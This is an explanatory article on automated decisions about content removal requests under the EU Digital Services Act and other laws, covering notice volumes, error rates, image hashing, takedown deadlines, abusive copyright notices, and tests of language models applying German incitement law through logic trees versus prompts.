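# Automated Decisions on Requests to Remove Harmful Content, and the Cost of Their Errors

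## Who decides removal requests, and how many there are

A removal request is a demand that an online service take down, or block access to, a piece of content, such as a post, a video, a product listing or a customer review. Some requests come from people whom a post defames or threatens, others from companies that own the copyright in a video, and others from police, regulators and courts. The largest services receive millions of them a year. Software helps sort these requests, and on some services it decides a large share of them with no person involved.

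Deciding a removal request is a kind of adjudication, though usually without a judge. Someone applies a general rule to a particular item, and the result affects people who had no part in writing the rule. Removing the content takes away the speaker's audience and sometimes their account, while leaving it up allows the harm to the person who complained to continue. The public also has an interest in being able to read lawful content and in not being exposed to unlawful content. Either decision can be wrong, and software that decides hundreds of thousands of requests makes many mistakes of both kinds.

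Most of the measured evidence comes from the European Union, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires platforms to publish figures. The Act has rules for online platforms of every size and a special regime for the biggest, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It also separates two kinds of removal request. A notice, under Article 16, comes from a user, a rights holder or another outsider, and the platform itself must judge it. A removal order, under Article 9, comes from a court or public authority and is binding.

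### Three questions inside one request

Suppose a former patient writes on a review site that a named dentist in Lyon reuses needles, and the dentist asks the site to delete the review. Whether the review is illegal depends on French defamation law and, in large part, on whether the accusation is true. Whether it breaks the site's house rules (its own terms and content policies) is a separate question, since a site may forbid lawful content and may allow harsh accusations. Whether the company must act depends on what it does and what it knows.

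The review site stores the text and can delete it, while the company that supplies the reader's internet connection only carries it. Under the DSA, a hosting service is not liable for illegal material its users post if it does not know about the material, or if it acts quickly once it does. A notice establishes that knowledge only if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The dentist's notice probably fails this test, since nothing in the review shows what happened in the surgery. So the review may well be illegal even though the site has no duty to remove it for now.

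The DSA defines illegal content broadly, as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so the same post can be illegal in one member state and lawful in another. The recital quoted in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) covers both material that is illegal in itself, such as hate speech, terrorist content and unlawful discriminatory content, and material that is illegal because it relates to illegal activities. House rules, by contrast, usually apply worldwide. Google explains in its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) that it typically blocks illegal content only in the country where it is illegal, but may remove content that breaks its own policies everywhere. A decision under house rules can therefore remove content far more widely than the law requires.

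According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), reviewers first check reported content against Facebook's own standards and consider the law only if the content passes. Between January and June 2025, 121,386 notices led to removal under those standards and 5,175 led to a restriction for illegality. Meta therefore did not need to decide whether the content was illegal in about 96% of the cases where a notice led to removal or restriction.

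Google describes the same order of review, yet YouTube's figures for the same months show the opposite pattern, with 417,129 actions on legal grounds and 7,019 on policy grounds. Much of the difference probably comes from how the companies classify removals. Copyright accounted for 422,018 of YouTube's notices, and Google seems to record copyright removals as legal ones, whereas Meta recorded all 45,392 of Facebook's removals after intellectual property notices as breaches of its own rules.

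The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. This figure reflects which ground platforms choose to record, so it does not show that only 1% of the removed content was illegal. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, audited the eight largest social media platforms in the EU and found that LinkedIn and Pinterest record content that breaks both the law and their rules as a breach of their rules alone. Snapchat was the only platform that systematically marked the overlap, and it did so in 28.9% of cases.

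### Who gives the answers

For a notice, the platform initially answers all three questions itself. Users can contest the result, and since the DSA took effect they have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms that made them. A court can still decide that the platform misread the law.

Approved reporters, which the DSA calls trusted flaggers, do not decide whether content is removed. They are organisations with expertise in some kind of illegal content. National regulators grant them their status, and platforms must give their notices priority. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) found that the status increases both the speed and the likelihood of platform action. Meta's figures are consistent with this. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed content after 317 of 401 notices from approved reporters, or 79%, against 19% for notices from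 users. Meta left out 339 further reports, none of which led to any action, because a technical fault kept it from telling whether they concerned Facebook or Instagram. Counting those reports lowers the success rate of approved reporters on the two services together from 72% to 46%. That is still more than twice the rate for ordinary users, though some of the difference must come from approved reporters choosing better targets and not from their status.

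Platforms have a smaller role when authorities or courts order removals, but they still make some decisions. When Meta receives an order, it again starts by checking the content against its own rules. If the content doesn't break them, Meta reviews whether the order is valid and may then block the content only in the country concerned.

### How many requests there are

The table gives the counts for four large services in the EU from January to June 2025. The data come from the Facebook and Google reports and Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025).

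| Service | Notices | Notices from approved reporters | Removal orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 935,387 | 3 | 0 |
| YouTube | 741,820 | 22 | 36 |
| Facebook | 653,888 | 401 | 1,965 |
| Instagram | 414,999 | 211 | 680 |

That makes about 2.75 million notices in six months, or about 5.5 million a year if the pace held. Approved reporters account for a tiny part of this at Meta and Google, and TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) also lists only 82 reports from them over the same half-year. Orders are rare too. Facebook and Instagram together received 2,645, a pace of about 5,300 a year, with Germany sending the most. Google's figure of 36 is not comparable, because Google counts only orders that meet the requirements of Article 9 and publishes other government requests separately.

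The notices are also spread very unevenly across services. Google Maps received 930,825 notices alleging defamation, most of them presumably about reviews of businesses. Tumblr, a blogging service, received roughly a hundred notices of all kinds in the same six months, according to its owner, Automattic.

Platforms differ as much in how they handle these notices as in how many they receive. Meta reports that people review all of its notices, and that a duplicate gets the decision a person made on the original. Google processed 616,632 of the Maps notices, about two thirds, and 221,631 of the YouTube notices with no human involvement. It took 934,193 actions on Maps in response to the 935,387 notices. One notice can lead to several actions, so these figures do not prove that nearly every complainant succeeded, but the ratio of actions to notices is far higher than on Facebook, which acted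 on 16% of defamation notices. Either the complaints to Maps are much better founded or Google is much more willing to grant them, and the published counts do not show which.

The counts also need careful reading because several notices can concern the same item. Social Media Today reported that in the second half of 2025 TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech, which concerned 30,128 distinct pieces of content. The number of notices depends, too, on how easy it is to send one. Meta has since promised the European Commission that it will make reporting easier, as described in the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. If Meta keeps that promise, its counts may rise with no change in what people post.

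Platforms count their restrictions in two places, and the counts can differ. They publish totals in periodic transparency reports, and for each restriction they also send a public database a statement of reasons, the explanation owed to the affected user. Since the second half of 2025 the reports have followed a common template, which should make it possible to check the two sources against each other, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo and colleagues compared them and found that, for the eight platforms, the reports add up to about 1.15 million actions following Article 16 notices in those six months, and the database to about 2.3 million. Snapchat alone accounts for most of the gap, with 2,961 actions in its report and 1,755,538 in the database. X reported 388,095 such actions but filed none of them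 in the database as resulting from an Article 16 notice. Platforms and the Commission were still discussing these inconsistencies on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. Some series look steady. YouTube took about 424,000 actions on notices in the first half of 2025 and about 419,000 in the second, or around 840,000 for the year.

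Even the higher total is far smaller than the number of items platforms remove without any notice. The eight platforms filed 630 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025, and less than 0.4% of those were for actions on Article 16 notices.

### What it would take to read them all

If a hypothetical service received 300,000 removal requests and a trained reviewer needed five minutes for each, reviewing them all would take 25,000 hours. At 160 hours a month, one person would need about thirteen years.

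Thirteen reviewers could clear the backlog in a year, so the volume alone does not show that people cannot do the job. The four services in the table would need about 240 full-time reviewers to handle their 2.75 million notices at five minutes each. Meta alone reported about 5,900 moderators for the EU in 2026, down from about 7,700 earlier in the year, according to Social Media Today.

The five-minute estimate is weak because review times vary so much. Five minutes is more than enough for a copy of a known spam post but far too short for the case of the dentist in Lyon, where a reviewer needs French, some knowledge of defamation law and evidence that neither side has supplied. At an hour each, reviewing the same notices would take nearly 2,900 people. The number of reports also changes over time. Reports of terrorism-related content on Instagram rose by almost 38% from one half-year to the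 next, according to Social Media Today, while reports in several categories on Facebook fell by double-digit percentages.

Five minutes of review per item is already impractical for the removals that platforms make on their own initiative. Reviewing 630 million decisions from eight platforms in six months at that speed would take about 55,000 people working full time. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a study by the British communications regulator, reports that items usually wait because reviewers are scarce, algorithms set the order of review, and each company must decide how much of one kind of error to accept to reduce the other.

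### Naming and counting the errors

The two kinds of error are wrongful removals, which take down content that broke neither the law nor the rule the service applied, and missed removals, which leave up content that should have come down.

This example uses the invented service and its 300,000 requests again, but ignores house rules and considers only whether the content is unlawful. In this example, 40% of the requests concern unlawful content (the base rate). The software flags 85% of the unlawful content (its recall) and wrongly flags 10% of the lawful content. The service removes whatever the software flags.

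There are then 120,000 unlawful items, of which the software removes 102,000 and misses 18,000. It also removes 18,000 of the 180,000 lawful items. Its precision, the share of removals that are correct, is therefore 102,000 out of 120,000, or 85%.

Now keep the software exactly as it is and change only the requests, so that 10% of them concern unlawful content.

| Invented example, 300,000 requests | 40% unlawful | 10% unlawful |
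|---|---|---|
| Unlawful items | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| Correct removals | 102,000 | 25,500 |
| Missed removals | 18,000 | 4,500 |
| Wrongful removals | 18,000 | 27,000 |
| All removals | 120,000 | 52,500 |
| Recall | 85% | 85% |
| Precision | 85% | about 49% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 88% | 89.5% |

More than half of the removals are now wrongful, although the software is no worse at telling lawful from unlawful content. There is now so much more lawful content that wrongly flagging 10% of it leads to more removals than correctly flagging 85% of the unlawful content. Precision equals (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + wrongful-flag rate × (1 − base rate)). For this software, it drops below one half when the base rate falls under about 10.5%.

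The bottom row of the table can mislead. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, rises as precision collapses, because most of the requests now concern lawful content and the software leaves most of that alone. Real figures can show a similar gap. In figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected for the second half of 2025, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15% for its automated moderation of user content. A system that removes almost nothing will nearly always be right if almost everything is permissible.

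The base rate also varies within a single service, depending on who is complaining and about what. In the first half of 2025, Facebook acted on 35% of intellectual property notices, 16% of defamation notices and 79% of the notices it attributed to approved reporters. These shares are only a proxy for the base rate, because they include Facebook's own mistakes. If 79% of requests concern unlawful content, the invented software's precision is about 97%; if 16% do, it is about 62%. A company that tested the software on approved reporters' notices and then used it on the public's defamation complaints would see wrongful removals rise from 3 to 38 in every 100 removals, with no change to the software.

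## How requests arrive and are sorted

The share of well-founded requests in a queue depends partly on how a service collects and sorts them. A typical platform receives each request through a form, checks that it is complete, looks for earlier requests about the same item, and compares the item with files it has already judged. It then acts on the request automatically, queues it for a person to review, or rejects it. Services order these steps differently, and small services may skip some.

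### The notice form

Article 16 of the DSA covers every hosting service, including web hosts and cloud storage. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, lists what the notice form must let a sender supply: an explanation of why the content is illegal, its exact location (normally a web address), the sender's name and contact details, and a statement that the sender honestly believes the notice is accurate and complete.

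The explanation is the most important part of a notice, and its length depends on the content. A notice about child abuse material needs almost none. A copyright notice must explain who owns the work and why no licence or exception covers the use. A defamation notice must explain why the factual claims are false, and the sender must be able to upload evidence. The dentist in Lyon would have to deny reusing needles and attach something like sterilisation records, and the site might still be unable to tell who is right.

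These duties bind the platform that designs the form, which breaks the rule if it hides the form or leaves no room for evidence. A sender may leave a field blank without breaking a rule, but the notice may then not give the platform legal knowledge of the content. Husovec recalls that some companies used to cap the number of notices from one internet address, which Article 16 now forbids. Germany fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 under an earlier national law, partly because its reporting form was too hard to find.

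The DSA waives the name requirement for notices about child sexual abuse offences, and organisations can file notices on behalf of victims, so victims don't have to give the platform their names.

A notice covers specific items that exist when the sender files it. The sender can list many addresses in one notice, but cannot use it to demand the removal of everything by one author or to oblige the platform to keep future copies off the service. Part of the European Parliament wanted such a "stay-down" duty, but the final text left it out.

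After receiving a notice, the platform must confirm receipt, tell the sender what it decided and how to contest the decision, and disclose whether it used software to make the decision. Article 16 applies only to allegedly illegal content. According to Husovec, legislators chose this limit deliberately because they did not want to recruit the public to enforce companies' private rules. In practice, legal notices can still lead to enforcement of those rules, since companies such as Meta check notices against them first.

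### Approved reporters and repeat offenders

Before the DSA, EU law made platforms treat careful and reckless senders of notices alike, which in Husovec's view rewarded volume over quality. Article 22 now gives priority to notices from approved reporters. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, applicants must show that they are expert at detecting illegal content, independent of any platform, and diligent, accurate and objective in their work. Approved reporters must publish a report at least once a year on the notices they sent and what each platform did with them.

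More than 70 organisations hold the status, including the Bank of Ireland and Child Focus, a Belgian child protection foundation. They send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to a Commission figure cited by the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026). Even if all their notices were accurate, the overall mix of requests would barely change.

Platforms ran private versions of this system long before it became law, and still do. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) summarises a Commission study that counted 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms. Organisers often picked members by reputation.

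Approved reporters can lose their status. A platform that receives many inaccurate notices from one of them must tell the national regulator, which can open an investigation, suspend the status during it and then revoke it. Platforms deal with ordinary senders themselves. Under Article 23, they must warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. They must weigh the number of bad notices, their proportion, the gravity of the misuse and, where they can tell, the sender's intention. Considering the proportion avoids penalizing senders for volume alone, since fifty bad notices out of fifty thousand is a low error rate. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines on approved reporters in the second half of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted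 flaggers under DSA*.

### Checks, duplicates and queues

Software can easily check whether a sender has filled in every field and whether the address leads to a live item. Checking the sender's identity is much harder, because Article 16 requires a name but no proof that the name is real. A platform could demand an identity document from everyone, but this would slow down or deter genuine victims, some of whom are reporting the theft of private material.

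Grouping duplicates saves a lot of work when many reports concern the same items, as on TikTok, where hate speech reports averaged nearly two per item. A platform can apply one decision to the whole group, as Meta does. But the first notice may be the weakest. Suppose a friend of the dentist reports the review with no explanation and the site rejects the notice. If the site's software copies that result to every later notice about the review, it will also reject the dentist's own notice, which includes evidence. A platform can avoid this by reopening the group whenever a new notice contains something the earlier ones lacked.

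The remaining requests go to one of the three destinations. On Google Maps, most notices are handled automatically. According to Ofcom, services commonly remove spam automatically, while other suspect items usually wait for a human reviewer and often stay visible in the meantime, though some services reduce their reach during the wait.

Services order that queue by how serious the suspected harm is, how many people are likely to see the item, and how likely a reviewer is to confirm the violation. In an invented example, one post is a crude insult that is 90% likely to break the rules and will reach 10,000 people, and another is a threat against a named woman that is 50% likely to break them and will reach 100. If the service gives the insult a severity of 1 and the threat a severity of 100, and multiplies the three numbers, the insult scores 9,000 and the threat 5,000, so the reviewer sees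 the insult first. If the threat's severity is 200 instead, it scores 10,000 and goes first. Someone at the company chooses that severity weight, usually out of public view, and the choice affects how long the woman waits as much as the number of reviewers does.

### Matching known images

Many requests concern pictures or videos that the platform has already judged. To recognise them, the platform stores a fingerprint, or hash, of each one, which is a short string of digits computed from the file.

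A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies. Any change to the file, even to one pixel, produces a completely different string, so cropping a picture or saving it again defeats the match. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which change little when the picture changes little. PDQ, a method that Facebook released in 2019, works in four steps:

1. It shrinks the picture to a 64 by 64 grid of brightness values, which discards colour and fine detail.
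2. It describes the grid as a sum of wave-like patterns of light and dark, and keeps the 256 broadest ones.
3. It writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the rest, which gives a string of 256 digits.
4. It compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their strings differ. Facebook suggested treating 31 or fewer differences as a match.

If the digits of two unrelated pictures were independent coin tosses, the strings would differ in about 128 places, with a standard deviation of 8. A threshold of 31 is about twelve standard deviations below that average, so chance matches would be extremely rare. Real pictures resemble one another more than this assumes, but the calculation still suggests that most bad matches have other causes. One is that the fingerprint covers the picture but ignores its context, including the caption, so a newspaper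 that reproduces a propaganda image to condemn it gets the same match as the propagandist. The other is a wrong entry in the database.

Meta stores images and videos that reviewers have marked as violating or not violating its rules in what it calls Media Matching Service banks, and its software applies the same decision to each new copy. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes an error in one of these banks. The report is by the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon depicting police violence in Colombia to a bank, and the software then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. 215 affected users appealed, and 98% of them won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

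A reviewer who wrongly removes 1% of 1,000 posts makes ten errors. If the same reviewer adds 1,000 images to a bank with the same error rate, ten entries will be wrong, and if people post each of those images 200 times, the software will wrongly remove 2,000 posts. The number of wrongful removals grows with the popularity of the image, so the worst errors will tend to involve widely shared images, such as a protest cartoon. The 215 appeals in the Colombian case are a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, because many users never appeal.

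Deleting one entry likewise stops every future removal it would cause. The Board held that the success rate of the appeals should have triggered a review. A rule that sent any entry back to a reviewer after ten successful appeals would have caught the error with the cartoon early. The rule would help less with images whose posters are too frightened or indifferent to appeal.

Missing entries cause the opposite error. In 2024 the Board considered two sexual deepfakes, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian public figure. Meta had added the American image to a bank based on media reports. The Indian case had received no press coverage, and Meta added that image only after the Board asked about it. A private person whose image attracts no press attention is in the same position and has to find and report each copy.

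### Deadlines

The DSA sets no deadline in hours for deciding an ordinary notice, but other laws do. The strictest deadlines apply to intimate images, terrorist content and government orders.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 and gave platforms one year to comply with its removal rules. Under the text in the Congressional Record, *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025), a person who appears in an intimate image published without consent, real or AI-generated, can ask a platform to remove it. The request must contain a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of good-faith belief that the person did not consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The duty covers public services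 that mainly host user content and sites that regularly publish such images, but not email or internet access providers.

The EU's Terrorist Content Online Regulation of 2021 gives platforms one hour to comply with a removal order after receiving it. National authorities issue these orders, so the platform does not have to judge the content first. An authority must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending its first order to a company.

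An amendment to India's IT Rules took effect on 20 February 2026. It shortened the deadline for complying with court and government orders from 36 hours to three, and the deadline for acting on a complaint about intimate images from 24 hours to two.

| Rule | Who starts the clock | Limit | Cost of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 16 | Anyone | None in hours; a "timely" decision | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
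| US Take It Down Act | The person shown, or a representative | 48 hours | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| India, orders | A court or the government | 3 hours | Loss of protection from liability |
| India, intimate images | The person shown, or a representative | 2 hours | Loss of protection from liability |
| EU terrorist content | A national authority | 1 hour | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover for systematic failure |

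Short deadlines force companies to automate mainly when requests are numerous or come in bursts. If 10,000 requests arrive together after a leak and each takes five minutes to review, the work takes 833 hours. With a 48-hour deadline, about 52 reviewers could finish it in two eight-hour shifts each. A three-hour deadline would require 278 people working at once, and a one-hour deadline 833, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Software is the obvious alternative. The one-hour rule for terrorist content is easier to meet because there are few orders. According to the European Commission's 2024 report on the regulation, there had been at least 349 by the end of 2023. A company can meet that deadline with a person on call, though a small company may struggle to staff the night.

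The American law puts more pressure on the decision, because the platform must judge whether a request is valid and faces penalties only for ignoring valid ones. If ignoring a request carries a 1% chance of the maximum penalty, the expected cost of ignoring it is about $531. Removing the image costs almost nothing, because the Act shields platforms from claims over good-faith removals even if the image is lawful. Section 3, which contains the removal rules, has no counter-notice procedure for the person who posted the image and no penalty for a false request. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, acknowledges that sharing intimate images without consent does serious harm but calls the statute a "weapon of mass censorship".

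Two phrases in the Act reduce the pressure to remove content. The shield applies only where the unlawful publication is apparent from the facts or circumstances, so a platform that removes everything without review may fall outside it. A platform violates the Act when it fails to "reasonably comply", which should protect a company that checked a doubtful request carefully and refused it. No court ruling has yet shown how much either phrase helps a platform, so a cautious legal department will probably not want to rely on them.

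Companies can use fingerprints to meet the duty to remove copies. A cryptographic hash is enough to find exact copies. The National Law Review notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that enforces these rules, has also advised businesses to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing. If companies follow this advice with perceptual hashes, they will catch cropped and resaved copies too, but any false request they approve will block the image whenever someone tries to post it again, as the wrong entry did with the Colombian cartoon.

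Enforcement has so far been mild. The FTC (2026) sent reminder letters to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, before opening a complaints website on 19 May 2026. It also sent warnings to 12 "nudify" sites, which generate fake nude pictures, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). According to the template for these warnings, FTC staff had made no formal finding of a violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still urged victims to report platforms that miss the deadline. The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the removal rules by early December.

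### Copyright notices and false claims

Copyright holders began sending removal requests by software long before anyone else, so copyright is the best place to study automated complaints. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a hosting service keeps its protection from liability if it removes material promptly after a valid notice. Rights holders responded by hiring companies that search the web and generate notices in bulk.

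*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) combines interviews with platforms and notice senders with a random sample of about 1,800 requests. The sample came from more than 108 million requests made over six months, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sample, the targeted material plainly did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. At that rate, about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests would have been mistaken. Counting requests with other defects, such as a possible fair use defence or an unclear description of the work, 28.4% of the sample raised clear questions about validity. The 4.2% figure is the more reliable measure of error, because a questionable request is not necessarily a wrong one. Both figures mostly reflect requests from a few large senders to one search engine a decade ago.

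Automated matching now handles most copyright claims on YouTube, the largest video service. Its Content ID system compares uploads with reference files from rights holders and makes a claim when it finds a match. YouTube reported about 2.2 billion such claims for 2024. It receives far fewer copyright notices through the EU's notice system, but the two counts measure different things, since rights holders usually respond to a Content ID match by taking the video's advertising revenue and leaving it online. If even one Content ID claim in a thousand were wrong, there would be 2.2 million wrong claims a year.

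Formal notices are far fewer but can do more damage, because platforms count them against the account. Channel 781 News, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, posts excerpts from the local public access television station's recordings of city meetings. In September 2023 the station sent YouTube three notices covering fifteen videos. YouTube removed the videos, counted three strikes and temporarily disabled the whole account days before a local election.

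The journalists sued and lost under section 512(f) of the DMCA, which makes a person liable for knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a notice. According to *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026), the federal court held that a sender may rely on a subjective belief that the material infringes, even an unreasonable and self-serving one. Gedlu works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights organisation that represented the journalists and plans to appeal, so this wording comes from the losing side. The federal appeals court for the western states had already held that a sender's honest belief need not be reasonable, although in *Lenz v. Universal* it also required senders to consider fair use before filing.

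Under the ruling, careless senders face little legal risk, because someone who never thinks hard about fair use will find it easier to hold an honest belief than someone who does. If the decision stands, platforms that want better notices will have to screen them or suspend bad senders themselves. The DSA already requires platforms to suspend such senders. Husovec suggests that a platform that has to compensate a wronged user could also use the good-faith statement to recover the money from a dishonest sender.

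Other requests are outright fraud, sent by people who know that their claims are false. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a lawsuit filed in Florida in November 2026 by a company that sells photo books of dog breeds under the name The Dog Book. In October, Meta received six copyright notices against the company's Instagram posts and acted on them. All six named "The dog book" as the rights holder, so the company appeared to be complaining about itself. A man then contacted the company and said that he was responsible for the notices and that a client was paying him $1,000 to get its accounts banned. He offered to withdraw the notices if the company took its pages offline for 30 hours, long enough for him to collect his fee.

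The company blames a rival publisher and says it lost more than $600,000. No court has tested these allegations, and the defendants have yet to appear. Van der Sar knows of no earlier American suit against a vendor accused of selling takedowns and suspensions as a service. Scammers have also allegedly abused Rights Manager, Meta's copyright tool, to claim other people's videos and bring strikes against the owners' accounts.

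Comparing the claimant's name with the account's might have stopped the copyright notices against The Dog Book. Account holders can delete their own posts, so a notice in which the two names match warrants closer review. A match doesn't prove fraud, since the owner of a hacked account might have to send such a notice. The later attacks on the company would have been harder to screen. According to the complaint, someone reported its Facebook accounts more than four hundred times in a few weeks for showing sexually explicit content, when they showed dogs, books and marketing copy.

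## How software decides whether a post is illegal

Fingerprints match only content that a platform has already judged. For a new post, software has to apply a rule to the text. This is fairly easy when the rule bans abusive language, because abusive posts usually contain abusive words. Deciding whether a post breaks the law is much harder, because most abusive posts are legal and the illegal ones look much like the rest.

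Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, took 425 German tweets that earlier researchers had labelled abusive or insulting and checked them against the EU's minimum standard for criminal hate speech, which binds every member state. Fewer than 1% met that standard. Software that removed all 425 as illegal under it would have been wrong about roughly 421 of them.

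### The elements of an offence

Lawyers divide an offence into elements, which are conditions that must all hold before anyone has committed it. One example is § 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred, which carries a sentence of three months to five years in prison. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, divides the first variant of this offence into three elements:

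1. The post makes an attack, either by inciting hatred or by calling for violent or arbitrary measures.
2. The attack has a protected target, which may be a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or an individual who belongs to one of these.
3. The post is suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace.

This makes six yes-or-no questions, two for the attack, three for the target and one for the public peace:

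punishable = (hatred OR call for violence) AND (group OR section of the population OR individual) AND suited to disturb the peace

One "yes" is enough to satisfy the attack or the target, but a single missing element means that there is no offence.

Von Cossel works through a real dispute over whether a post is illegal. The post calls "German potatoes" a "degenerate subhuman race" that deserves "nothing less than to be wiped out and replaced". "Potato" is derogatory slang for ethnic Germans. The post counts as an attack because it calls for violence. Its target is protected because Germans are a national group, and they also count as a section of the population because they make up only about 90% of the country's residents. The third element, a disturbance of the public peace, is missing. According to the legal commentary that von Cossel follows, it requires a realistic threat of exclusion,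 which a majority does not face. All three elements are required, so the post is not punishable under this provision.

If the sentence attacked a small minority in the same words, the third answer would probably change, and so would the outcome. To get both cases right, software needs information about which group is a majority in Germany and how lawyers interpret the phrase "public peace". That interpretation is open to argument, and a court that took a different view of the third element would reach the opposite result on the same facts.

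Differences between national law and the EU standard also make the decision harder. The EU standard does not protect people attacked simply as "refugees", because the word refers to no particular race, religion or origin, but German law can protect them as a section of the population. Germany also applies a public peace condition, which the EU standard does not include but allows member states to add. Courts must also weigh the speaker's freedom of expression against the dignity of the people attacked, and the post alone may not contain enough information to settle that.

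### Three ways to apply the rule

To build a classifier, people label several thousand posts as lawful or unlawful, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier learns the labellers' habits, including unwritten ones. It needs many unlawful examples, which are rare, and people have to label posts again when the law changes. A basic classifier gives only a verdict or a score, without reasons. Zufall and colleagues found that a model trained directly on "punishable or not" did poorly, while models trained on two narrower questions (whether the post targets a protected group, and whether it incites hatred or violence) did better.

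The second method is to give a language model the rule in a prompt. Von Cossel tried a short prompt and a long one. The short prompt was an instruction to judge whether a comment was punishable under § 130(1) and answer yes or no. The long prompt added the statutory text, a definition of each element, an explanation of how the elements combine, and an instruction to go through them in order, as a German law student would in an exam. A company can change a prompt in minutes and needs no labelled examples. But the model's final answer can contradict its own steps. For example, it can classify a post as punishable after concluding that the post doesn't threaten the public peace.

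The third method prevents that kind of inconsistency. A lawyer draws the logic tree, and a language model answers each question in it separately, using a short note on how courts interpret that element. Ordinary code then combines the answers into a verdict. A reviewer can see which answer decided the case, and when a court changes the meaning of an element, the lawyer only has to rewrite the note for that element.

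A legal researcher with no special knowledge of § 130 built the tree in about three hours, then spent another four or five refining it on about 50 posts that were not part of the test. But a platform would need a separate tree for every offence in every country where it operates, and someone would have to keep them all up to date.

Because the tree requires every element to be present, one wrong "no" clears an unlawful post. Suppose the model correctly recognises each of the three elements 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It will then catch about 86% (0.95³) of unlawful posts. At 80% per element, it will catch only 51%. Requiring every element also reduces wrongful removals. If a lawful post lacks two elements and the model wrongly finds each one present 10% of the time, it will make both mistakes in only 1% of cases. Lawful posts that lack just one element, like the one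 about potatoes, are much less protected.

### Testing trees against prompts

Von Cossel compared the tree with the two prompts on 868 German posts. They came from a set of 1,000 that Zufall and colleagues had collected from court decisions, news comments, social media and volunteers who made posts up. Two paid annotators without legal training had labelled each post, and von Cossel kept only those on which they agreed. The table gives precision (the share of flagged posts that were unlawful), then recall (the share of unlawful posts that were flagged).

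| Model | Tree | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

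The three best models had a precision of 0.80 to 0.86 with the tree, while all six models had a precision of 0.28 to 0.49 with prompts alone. The published rates imply that about 80 of the 868 posts were unlawful. Mistral Large found about 71 of them with either the short prompt or the tree, but it flagged about 130 lawful posts with the prompt and about 12 with the tree.

Adding legal text to the prompt did not fix the problem. The long prompt raised Mistral's precision but made it miss an additional fifth of the unlawful posts, and it changed the other models' precision by less than ten points, sometimes downwards. Von Cossel attributes this to the models drifting from the legal question to a moral one. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime under a different subsection, § 130(3), but most of the prompted models flagged posts about it under § 130(1), sometimes because the post merely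 mentioned the subject. A platform might not mind the wrong subsection if the post really denied the Holocaust, but it should mind if the model flagged a history teacher's post.

The tree helped the weaker models much less. GPT-5 mini caught only one unlawful post in seven, as one would expect if it recognised each element about half the time. DeepSeek V3 flagged more lawful posts than unlawful ones. A company therefore can't assume that a tree tested with one model will work with another, and it should test the tree again whenever it upgrades to a newer model.

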